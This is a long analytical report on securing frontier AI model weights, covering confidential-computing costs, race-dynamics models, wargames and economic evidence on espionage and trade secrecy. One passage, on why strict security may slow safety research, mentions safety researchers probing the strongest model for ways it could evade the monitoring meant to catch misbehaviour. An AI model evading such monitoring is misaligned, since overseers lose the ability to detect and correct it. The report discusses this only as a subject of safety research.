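The two studies differ mainly in how the encryption worked. Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption between chips in software because Nvidia had not released the drivers they needed. They first checked their code against a single real H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid used the encryption that comes with the newer B200. Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per chip at a time, which left little computing to offset the time spent communicating. The B200 figures are the better guide to current hardware, though the two studies split the work between chips differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

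Even so, the B200 figures probably understate how much protection would slow a frontier training run. Such runs use many machines, and confidential computing on this hardware blocks the direct route between a chip's memory and the network. Data has to go through the CPU instead, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much that slows training. They also work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but not whether the protection would stop an attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* finds security gaps in today's chips, whose makers don't claim they resist physical attacks, and stronger protection could slow training more.

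Protection also switches off the tools that show how long a chip spends on each operation, because an attacker could use the timings to infer secrets. Engineers rely on those tools to make training faster. They could still study performance on an unprotected machine with a model that isn't sensitive, but that adds a step to work that directly advances capabilities.

Asad and Grunseid found a few things that help other people run models. Fuller bundling of commands cut the wait for the first token by about two thirds in one test, with or without encryption. When serving MiniMax-M2.7, four chips gave 94% of the output of eight. Any company serving that model could use these findings to save money. This spillover is direct but minor, since companies tune their servers anyway and the bundling feature already existed.

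### Whether strict security slows safety research more

Some safety researchers argue that security strong enough to stop a state would slow AI research much more than people in the field expect. A secure lab has to limit both who uses the newest model and what they do with it. Researchers then wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. Frequent interruptions may also lower morale. And if the lab doesn't trust its newest model, researchers can't freely use it as an assistant, which will slow them more as models approach the ability of human researchers.

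Security measures slow all research, but the same people think they may slow safety research most. Nobody has a general theory of how to align an AI system, so much of the work is testing the strongest model available. Researchers test training methods on it, or look for ways it could evade the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. A weaker model may behave differently. Researchers who want to make models more capable, by contrast, can often try an idea on a small model first.

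The claim that strict security slows research is convincing, since the enclave rules alone would lengthen many experiments. It is less certain that security slows safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers also need the strongest model when they train it further or use it to write code. Which group loses more would depend partly on how the lab divides access. A lab could reserve more access for safety work, though commercial pressure would favor capabilities work. If safety research did lose more, AI would advance more slowly, but each new model would have less safety work behind it, which might not be an improvement.

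People who make this argument generally still want the security, because they think protecting a technology that could do extreme harm is well worth slower research.

Brundage is more optimistic about how much security measures slow research. He accepts much of the case made by people he calls "security doomers", who think that states will always be able to steal AI systems, or that preventing theft would slow research too much to be worth the effort. When he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He therefore considers any measure that would slow a company's research by half untenable, but he thinks most measures would slow it far less.

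His answer is to concentrate on the weights, because they are very large and almost all uses of a model, including most research inside the lab, can go through a controlled interface. He compares them to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which people all over the world rely on every day without needing a copy, though some would be worth billions to a thief. Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, since an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. RAND, in its later study of such secrets, calls the problem manageable and suggests that most frontier developers may already be taking many of the measures at the lower levels.

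Brundage also expects costs to fall as governments and companies share research and designs. Progress in confidential computing partly supports this. He reported that, by all accounts, the technology couldn't yet handle models as large as those in companies' products. Asad and Grunseid have since used it to run models of 229 and 397 billion parameters on one machine, though this doesn't show whether it would work for the largest systems.

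The two positions mostly concern different amounts of security, so they disagree less than they seem to. A lab could protect its weights with an interface, two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data, while its researchers still discussed ideas freely and tested code on weaker models. This would probably slow the lab only moderately. Isolating the whole network and limiting each researcher to part of the information slow research more, but they also protect against sabotage and the theft of ideas.

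But Brundage's cheaper package may not be enough to protect against a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows lighter building rules for a lab that is worried only about its weights and keys, but still requires the isolated network and the enclaves. No one appears to have published a comparison of researchers' output before and after adopting either arrangement, so the size of the slowdown is a matter of judgement.

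### Candidates for direct spillover

Confidential computing could bring AI developers new customers. The hardware that hides weights from a machine's operator also hides the customer's data, so a hospital or bank that refuses to send records to an ordinary AI service might accept a protected one. Developers could also use more chips, because they could run their models in data centres they don't fully trust. Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their output, so losing only a few per cent of output makes this market more plausible.

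The technology is part of weight security, but the new customers are a commercial by-product. They would speed up AI development indirectly, and only if the developer used the extra income or computing power for larger models.

Cleaner infrastructure is a more plausible way for security to speed up research, because the improvement comes from the security work itself. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets employees reach many systems with one login and makes those systems both safer and easier to use. Thiergart wants labs to radically simplify their training software, since complex systems give attackers more ways in. Simpler software is often easier to repair and change, and a record of exactly which signed code ran would help researchers repeat an experiment. But a lab has to rebuild tools that already work, and its researchers lose time while they adapt. Any gain also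 stays inside the lab unless the lab publishes what it built.

Brundage wants some of this work published. He proposes free, well-documented software that shows how to let employees query and fine-tune a model without letting them copy it. A small developer could use that software to set up its own fine-tuning service, so this would be direct spillover in the strict sense. The benefit would be modest, because free fine-tuning tools already exist and the software would mainly add security.

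Limits on outgoing data could have a less obvious spillover. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a design in which the strongest model sends out only a strictly limited number of bits, in answer to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the response. If a few bits of advice make a cheap model much better, companies could use the same method to get more out of cheap models for reasons unrelated to theft. The research has a clear security purpose, so any such gain would count as a capability externality of weight security.

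Defensive tools raise the most serious concern, because models that learn to hack probably get better at programming too. A lab will find the flaws in its own systems faster with such a model, and the SL5 draft already predicts that AI models will take on critical security engineering. But this work is related to weight security, not part of it. A lab can search its systems with whatever model it already has, and it would train better programming models for its customers even if it had no weights to protect. The exception would be a lab that trained a model specifically to attack its own enclaves, since the capability gained would be an unwanted side effect of securing the weights.

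## How the risk of theft changes the incentive to race, in formal models

Securing weights could speed up AI by making developers keener to finish first, even if it teaches nobody how to train a stronger model. Peter Jordan, the sceptic who grants that there is a consensus for stronger security, argues this in *Hot Take* by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few people would pay for it. AGI would come only from a rich group that wanted everyone to have it and funded it as philanthropy. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so the incentive to invest and race would be huge. The real world is in between. Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal from the leading labs, but most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security reduces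 the number of actors who can steal what someone else paid to develop, so he expects it to make investing and racing more attractive.

Security also makes losing the race worse. A country that expects to steal the winner's model won't be without AGI for long, so coming second does it less harm. If the winner's weights are secure, the loser has no AGI while its rival does. Better security on one side therefore gives both sides a reason to try harder.

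### A worked example with two rivals

In an example with illustrative numbers, two parties race to build a model. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but if the loser steals the winner's weights, each gets 50. A party's stake in the race is its payoff from winning minus its payoff from losing.

Suppose the probability of theft is 0.8. The winner can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, and the loser can expect 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the stake is only 20. If one party improves its security and cuts the chance that its weights will be stolen to 0.4, it can expect 80 if it wins and still 40 if it loses, so its stake rises to 40. Its rival's stake also rises to 40, because the rival can still expect 60 if it wins but only 20 if it loses, now that theft is harder. If both parties improve their security, the winner can expect 80 and the loser 20, so the stake is 60.

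Predicting spending from the stakes requires a model of the race. In a standard contest model, a party that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). One more unit of spending is worth the party's stake times y/(x + y)², and the party stops adding spending when this falls to 1. If the two parties have equal stakes, each spends a quarter of its stake.

| Who improves security | Stake for each party | Spending by each party | First party's expected payoff after spending | Second party's expected payoff after spending |
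|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| First party only | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 15 | 35 | 35 |

Spending on the race triples. The last two columns also show that each party does better by securing its weights, whether or not the other does (50 rather than 45 if the other doesn't, 35 rather than 30 if it does). But if both secure their weights, each gets 35, instead of the 45 each would get if neither did. Their extra spending cancels out, since each still has an even chance of winning. These payoffs leave out the cost of the security, the harm from misuse of stolen models, and any benefit of the research to other people.

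The direction of the effect depends less on the exact assumptions than its size does. If one party had to spend four times as much to get the same result, both would spend 16% of the stake rather than 25%, but security would still triple spending. If competition between two copies of a model reduced its value, so that each party got only 30 after a theft, security on one side would raise that side's stake from 20 to 48 and the rival's from 20 to 32.

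A much more important assumption in this example is that the theft happens after the race, when only the prize is left to divide. A theft halfway through the race would change who is ahead, and the main reply to Jordan depends on that effect.

### Why investors pay for models that thieves could copy

Jordan points out that current investment in AGI is a problem for his own argument. If weak security made AI a bad investment, nobody should be putting much money into AGI now, since several governments would steal it as soon as it existed. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round with the explicit goal of building AGI. Jordan is also puzzled that companies pay to develop open-source models, and he wonders whether the explanation is the same.

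It may well be. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered why a company would pay for research and then give the results away. The usual economic argument resembles Jordan's: a company that can't stop others using its ideas can't earn monopoly profits from them, so it invests less. But Bostrom lists several motives that don't depend on a monopoly:

- Copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first gets a head start.
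- A company may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company owns the ore that a new technique can reach.
- Doing original research keeps a company's staff able to understand and use what others discover.
- Talented researchers want to publish, so openness helps a company to hire them.

Nobody builds a reputation on work that a thief keeps secret, but theft leaves the other motives about as strong as publication does. The ore corresponds to an AI company's customers, computers and staff. A foreign intelligence agency that copies the weights gets none of these, and it would have trouble openly selling the stolen model to the company's customers.

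Suppose that the winner in the worked example also gains 300 that theft cannot remove. With the theft risk at 0.8, the stake is now 320 instead of 20. If both parties cut the risk to 0.4, the stake rises by 12.5% to 360, and each party's spending goes from 80 to 90. Security still adds 10 to each party's spending, but the race was already intense. The 300 must include only gains that depend on winning. Customers and computers that a company would keep after losing add to its stake only to the extent that having the best model makes them worth more.

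This answer to the puzzle weakens the argument that better security would make companies race harder. If most of the commercial prize is already safe from thieves, better security can't add much to it. Investors may also expect security to improve before it matters much, in which case current funding already reflects some of the effect Jordan predicts.

The answer works less well for governments. A state that wants AGI for military advantage doesn't care much about customers, and a rival with the same model could cancel most of that advantage. Its situation is closer to the first version of the example, in which theft threatens the whole prize. So the racing argument is probably stronger for competition between the United States and China than between OpenAI and Anthropic.

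Bostrom could not say whether a rule that pushed all developers towards openness would speed up or slow down research. It would weaken their incentives, but it would also reduce duplicated work and let ideas move freely. Theft brings less of these benefits, because a thief doesn't publish what it takes and the victims learn nothing from each other. Preventing theft therefore strengthens incentives without giving up much shared knowledge. This supports Jordan's position, although preventing theft also slows down the thief.

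### What a larger prize does to safety

A developer that is desperate to win can take less care as well as spend more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later work on AI races often builds on their model. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

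A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it measures how much less the losers get than the winner, as a share of what the winner gets. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the gap in value between winning and losing when disaster is avoided. The runner-up stays back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as overtaking, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum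 of 1, without being overtaken. The winner's safety therefore rises with the size of its lead and falls as e grows.

This model does not include theft, but we can apply it to the payoffs from the worked example. With a theft risk of 0.8, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, so e is 20/60, or one third. With a risk of 0.4, they get 80 and 20, so e is 60/80, or three quarters. If better security cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.4, safety for a leader with a lead of 0.25 falls from 0.75 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 67%, even though nobody's ability to build AI has changed.

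The same model also gives a reason to favor security. If teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again up to a maximum of 1. A thief that couldn't otherwise compete becomes an extra team once it has a stolen model to build on, and going from two teams to four halves the safety level if it was below the maximum with two teams. Security that keeps such teams out makes the race safer, even though it also raises the value of winning.

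The model omits two things that matter for studying theft. The first is harm from anyone but the winner. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, so a thief that runs a stolen copy carelessly does no harm, although preventing such harm is one of the main reasons to secure weights. The second is timing. The model predicts how careful the winner is, but any effect on when AI arrives has to be inferred from the assumption that less careful teams finish sooner.

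### Whether later models include theft

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) comes closest to modelling theft, though it is about charity. It extends Armstrong's model by having every developer promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If developers value the donations as much as keeping the money, promising half the prize halves e and doubles the safety that a leader can maintain. If they value the donations half as much, the same promise reduces e by a third.

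Theft also takes part of the prize from the winner, so it should have a similar effect. But a donation goes to causes the developers have agreed on, while theft gives a powerful model to whoever steals it. To offset the added incentive to race, developers who secure their weights could also promise to share the gains, which would shrink the gap between winning and losing without spreading the model. Bova and colleagues find that developers would often be better off if they all made such a promise, and that the benefit is greatest when the race is most dangerous. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

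The newest models add time and a risk of disaster that all developers share, but neither of the two described here includes theft. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Each firm's capability is the sum of its own past progress. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the danger is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen. Theft would presumably enter through profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's, but this is an interpretation of the model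 and not one of its results.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize of commercial leadership. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and customers. Each gains from being early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When the labs race, they take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule bound them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership, before correcting for the shared danger, closes over 90% of that gap in risk.

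These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then set the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that they raced at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap instead. If Gan is roughly right, anything that makes the prize much larger deserves attention, but the model doesn't show how much larger secure weights would make it.

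Gan considers a case that resembles unlimited theft, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Each lab would also face the full danger created by its own research, and the labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. If every lab could instantly steal everything from the others, the result would presumably be the same. Real theft is slower, often runs in one direction, and may capture the weights without the methods. Gan notes that real open-source releases also fall short, because they are late and incomplete and reach foreign rivals too. The model can't test Jordan's claim that investors would spend less if they expected theft, because its computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do.

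Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss theft directly in *Against racing to AGI*, but in a philosophical argument, not a formal model. They argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, partly because the winner may not get the overwhelming advantage that supporters of a race expect. As long as states can steal weights, a competitor skilled enough to use and improve a stolen model could keep catching up.

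If so, better security removes a reason not to race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons not to race that better security would not remove. An overwhelming advantage might require a very large lead, which may be hard to get even without theft, and a country that is about to lose might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres, similar to the preemptive strike that Chaver mentions.

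Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the race as a table of payoffs. If neither country races, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2 on the view they are criticising and 1 once they count the risks. In both versions, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. They don't count theft separately. If, for example, the threat of theft cut the lone racer's payoff to 2.5 and raised the other's to 1.5, with 1 each if both raced, a country would do better by holding back whatever the other did. Securing the weights would then restore the original payoffs and make racing the better choice again. Only the order of these numbers matters, as they say of their own, and no one has shown that theft is enough to change the order in reality.

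### Simulated races in which theft was common

Role-playing games allow for things these models leave out, such as spies, broken promises and elections. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, and try to develop radically transformative AI. The three lead facilitators each listed their observations, then grouped them in a session led by a fourth person.

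Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games, but the players usually raced anyway. This counts against the extreme form of Jordan's argument, in which easy theft leaves nobody willing to invest. When all research was public, the companies still almost always ended up racing each other, because each wanted to be first to the next advance and competed for the best researchers. In Gan's ideal case, by contrast, openness reduces the pressure to race.

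Players also adapted to theft in ways the simple contest leaves out. They built up their hacking ability as well as their research ability, and late in a game one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in hacking. A theft on the last turn could then immediately change who was ahead, and it often destabilised the game. Some players responded with further attacks and others opened negotiations. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both blocs went on to deploy the most advanced AI. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

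However, the games are weak evidence about the effect of better security. Their designers wanted conditions that resembled a race and gave players goals to match, so the races aren't surprising. Dice determined whether an attack succeeded. The facilitators relied on their notes and impressions, and they didn't compare games with strong security to games with weak security. The races might have been even fiercer if theft had been impossible. The games do suggest that a late theft can be especially dangerous.

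### A secure lead as time for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for security in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long forecast of the coming decade in AI, centres on timing. He worries most about a theft just before AI begins to automate AI research. China could then use the stolen model to speed up its own research, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. Both countries would have to rush through the most dangerous period, since even a few months' lead might decide who was militarily dominant. He argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make its systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

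Bostrom argued that a narrow lead is dangerous because some safety work may be possible only once the rest of a system is finished. If that work takes six months and a rival is three months behind, a careful developer has to give up either the work or the lead. The developer faces the same choice if safety makes a system slower or less capable. Bostrom was writing about open research, but theft narrows a lead in the same way.

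In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the gap between winning and losing. Jordan's argument concerns e, which security raises by making winning worth more compared with losing. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns Δ, which security may also raise, because the runner-up can't catch up by stealing. Security therefore makes the leader safer only if it raises Δ by a larger factor than e.

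In the worked example, e went from one third to three quarters, so the lead would have to grow at least 2.25 times as large to compensate. Aschenbrenner imagines a lead of years instead of months, a twelvefold increase. If that took Δ from 0.05 to 0.6, the leader's safety would rise from 0.15 to 0.8 even with the larger prize, and the chance of disaster would fall from 85% to 20%. On his assumptions, the reply holds by a wide margin. If theft happens only after the race, Δ stays the same and the racing argument holds instead.

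Aschenbrenner's assumptions are open to question, though, because the lead he describes is America's over China, which doesn't give an American company room to slow down when its rival is also American. Securing every American lab against Chinese spies would leave the race between those labs as close as before, and Brundage thought they were only months apart.

A leader might also fail to use its lead for safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader automatically takes as much care as it can without losing. But in the *Intelligence Rising* games, no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. Players who know the game is about to end may be more reckless than a real government would be. Still, security gives the leader only time, so the reply also depends on the leader wanting to be careful.

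### Restraint by agreement, and what spying reveals

Developers might also agree to slow down together. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that strong information security could make this easier by limiting how many actors have powerful models. The suggestion appears in one row of a table without a detailed argument, but a plausible one is that a pause by two countries would achieve little if a third could steal their best model and continue from there. Having fewer capable developers also reduces the number of parties who have to agree. Bostrom similarly argues that a large pool of competitors is likely to include at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

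Security would help with such an agreement but not replace it. Gan finds that when one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. He also models the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits, and finds that it doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from going faster as before. A rule that required strong security without limiting speed would have the same weakness.

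Spying can sometimes encourage restraint too. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may cut corners needlessly, and intelligence that the rival is far from finishing could reassure it. Spies can also check, imperfectly, whether others are keeping to an agreement. If better security stopped this kind of spying, it might make a race worse because each side would have to guess at the other's progress.

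In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing the teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, with a maximum capability of 1 and the largest possible gap between winning and losing. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the winner's safety level equals its lead. The leader is therefore more careful when its lead exceeds 0.5, but this happens only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it learns that its rival is close and takes more risk. On average, knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

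Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. When firms can hide their progress for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react later, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time. Real developers can also change course as they learn more, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to whether an agreement would last. Armstrong's model still gives a reason to doubt that news about a rival will usually make developers race less.

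A lab can secure its weights without hiding its progress. A cap on outgoing data, for instance, would hardly delay a short report of test results. A strictly isolated network with few trusted staff would conceal much more, but a lab that wanted to reassure its rivals could still publish test results or let inspectors in while keeping the weights secure.

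## What trade secrecy and espionage did to research in other industries

In the contest example, making theft harder either tripled spending on the race or raised it by an eighth, depending on how much of the prize a thief could take. We can't determine from theory which is more realistic, but economists have studied real changes in protection in other industries. The most useful cases are natural experiments, in which protection changed for reasons largely unrelated to the research. American trade-secret laws offer evidence on whether owners invest more when their secrets are safer. East German spying in the Cold War offers evidence on what a thief gains, and American secrecy orders in the Second World War offer evidence on the later work that is lost when other inventors can't build on a secret.

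### Whether owners invest more when their secrets are safer

A trade secret is valuable information that a company keeps from its competitors, such as a recipe or a production method. Starting in 1981, American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened the legal protection of such secrets. They adopted it at different times, and it added more protection in some states than in others. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), Png turned these differences into an index of legal protection and compared it with spending on research and development (R&D) by American companies between 1979 and 1998.

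Larger companies and those in high-tech industries spent more on R&D where protection was stronger. The average pharmaceutical company spent 3.2% more, and the average maker of computers and office equipment spent 3.1% more. Makers of soaps and of industrial machinery showed no significant change. This supports Jordan's view that safer secrets make research a better investment, at least in the industries most like AI, but the effect is small. If progress were proportional to spending, 3.2% more R&D would mean that a year's progress took about eleven fewer days.

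States chose when to adopt the law, which weakens the comparison. If states with growing research industries adopted it early, their R&D might have risen anyway. *Secrecy and Patents*, Png's companion paper on patents, deals with a similar problem by using three other uniform laws from the same period, because a state that readily adopts uniform laws of every kind probably had reasons for adopting this one that were unrelated to its inventors. The index also measures the law and not the risk of theft, so the 3% cannot be converted into the effect of moving a lab from SL3 to SL4.

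*Trade Secrets and Innovation*, by Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, examines a legal doctrine that lets employers restrict an inventor's move to another company if the inventor would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets there. The paper compares inventors in states that adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and finds that the doctrine harmed innovation. It finds no support for the explanation that inventors were combining fewer ideas. Because the paper measures innovation through patents, part of the decline could reflect companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. If the harm is real, it is a warning mainly for labs that restrict what their researchers may say or where they may work, and less for labs that only make model weights harder to copy.

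An actual theft can reduce research much more than the threat of one. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms in many industries between 1995 and 2024. China benefited in 80% of them. The victims' revenue and R&D fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies targeted without obtaining anything had no such fall, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the losses, rather than that spies picked firms that were about to decline.

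The victims' revenue and R&D fell by about the same proportion, so the firms seem to have kept spending a similar share of their smaller income on research. Kao and Tadepalli also found that firms hardly changed how they managed innovation after a theft. They went on patenting with foreign inventors, hiring Chinese graduates and operating in the same countries. This result is more relevant to Jordan's argument, which is about firms that expect theft. If firms that have just lost a secret react so little to the risk of losing another, it seems doubtful that a lower risk would greatly change other firms' investment plans. But the data cover only thefts that became public, and these may be unusually damaging.

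### What East Germany gained, and what it stopped doing

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures what East Germany gained from industrial espionage, using a surviving database from its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. The database lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied, with the date, source and keywords for each. The earlier working paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics received 100,279 items, about three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector.

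They then looked at whether a sector that received more stolen information, relative to its output, caught up faster with its West German counterpart over the next three years. They measured the gap in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and machinery doesn't explain. The main estimate controls for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected the whole economy, the size of the gap at the start, and patent applications, which stand in for ordinary research.

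An extra item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5%. Other methods gave similar or larger estimates:

| Method | Narrowing of the gap over three years |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5% |
| Leaving out computers and electronics | 4% |
| Dividing each item among sectors according to its keywords | 8% |
| Using only differences due to informants already active in 1970 | 6% |
| Using only differences due to the loss of productive informants | 11% |

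The last two rows address the most serious objection, that the Stasi may have spied hardest in sectors that it expected to catch up or fall behind. The Stasi could not have placed informants by 1970 in response to priorities that emerged later. Many of the informants who stopped reporting had probably retired, lost their jobs or come close to exposure, none of which depended on East German plans. As a further check, Glitz and Meyersson compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the stolen information. For 17 of them, the stolen information had no significant relationship with the productivity gap between that country and West Germany.

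The effect on the whole economy is less certain, and there is better evidence that spying helped than of how much it helped. The 2020 article estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The working paper implies that it would have been only about 2% lower. It puts West German productivity 189% above East German productivity in 1989 and estimates that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. Both versions rest on 16 sectors in a planned economy, and Glitz and Meyersson had to estimate how much capital each sector used.

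Spying also displaced East Germany's own research, as measured by patent applications. In comments reproduced by OODA Loop, a security news site, Meyersson called spying "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In November 1986, for example, the Stasi received a request for documents and samples on behalf of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics company, as part of East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing technology and a chip in 1988. But the historian Kristie Macrakis argues that espionage reached its limit with this chip, because advanced computing demanded so much more than earlier targets such as an IBM mainframe. Soviet thefts also often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

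Preventing theft would therefore have deprived East Germany of the stolen technology but given it more reason to do its own research. The loss would probably have mattered more. Stolen information still narrowed the gap by about 4% when Glitz and Meyersson did not adjust for patents and the initial gap, so that the estimate could reflect any research that spying displaced.

East Germany's thefts had no detectable effect on productivity growth in West German industry, whereas Kao and Tadepalli found heavy losses at American firms. One likely reason is that East and West German companies seldom competed for the same customers. A theft seems to hurt the owner more when the thief can use what it took to win the owner's customers.

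### What secrecy orders did to later invention

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent for as long as necessary. It issued over 11,000 orders, on about one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to study the harm secrecy had done. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret.

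Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared inventions that were secret for different lengths of time. A secret application from 1940 waited about two and a half extra years for its patent, while one from 1945 waited no significant extra time. He measured each group against ordinary patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the early group did worse.

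Secrecy reduced follow-on work on patents whose owners had no government contract for war research. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation. Citations in this period are a reasonable measure of follow-on work because they show that a later invention was closely related, whether or not its inventor had read the earlier patent. The missing citations were from other firms, not the owners, and were concentrated among inventions filed about three or four years later. After that, the difference faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause anyone to forget the originals permanently.

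Government contractors' patents showed no such loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have let enough of the people able to use it build on it. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, which may explain part of the difference.

Secrecy also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical catalogue contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy, but the 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

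Firms that received many secrecy orders moved away from the affected fields. If all of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field became secret, it was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than if hardly any did. The effect was larger for small firms and lasted until at least 1960. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the fall, because large firms rely more readily on secrecy, so their patenting should then have fallen most.

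The policy seems to have kept technology out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when officials lifted most of the orders. This doesn't show whether foreign spies already had the inventions. The citation record is also incomplete, since patents did not list earlier inventions until 1947. Gross could not estimate how much the policy harmed American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war.

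Companies also disclose less when they choose secrecy. In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents, although his other study found an increase in R&D. In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found that patents on processes fell disproportionately. Processes are easier to hide than products, which competitors can often buy and take apart. Their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure could substantially affect follow-on innovation.

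### How much of this applies to AI models

Glitz and Meyersson allowed three years for stolen information to affect East German productivity, because engineers had to learn a process and build the machinery for it. A stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips, so their estimates probably understate the gain from using one. The estimates are a better guide to how much the theft helps in building the next model, since the thief still has to learn the methods.

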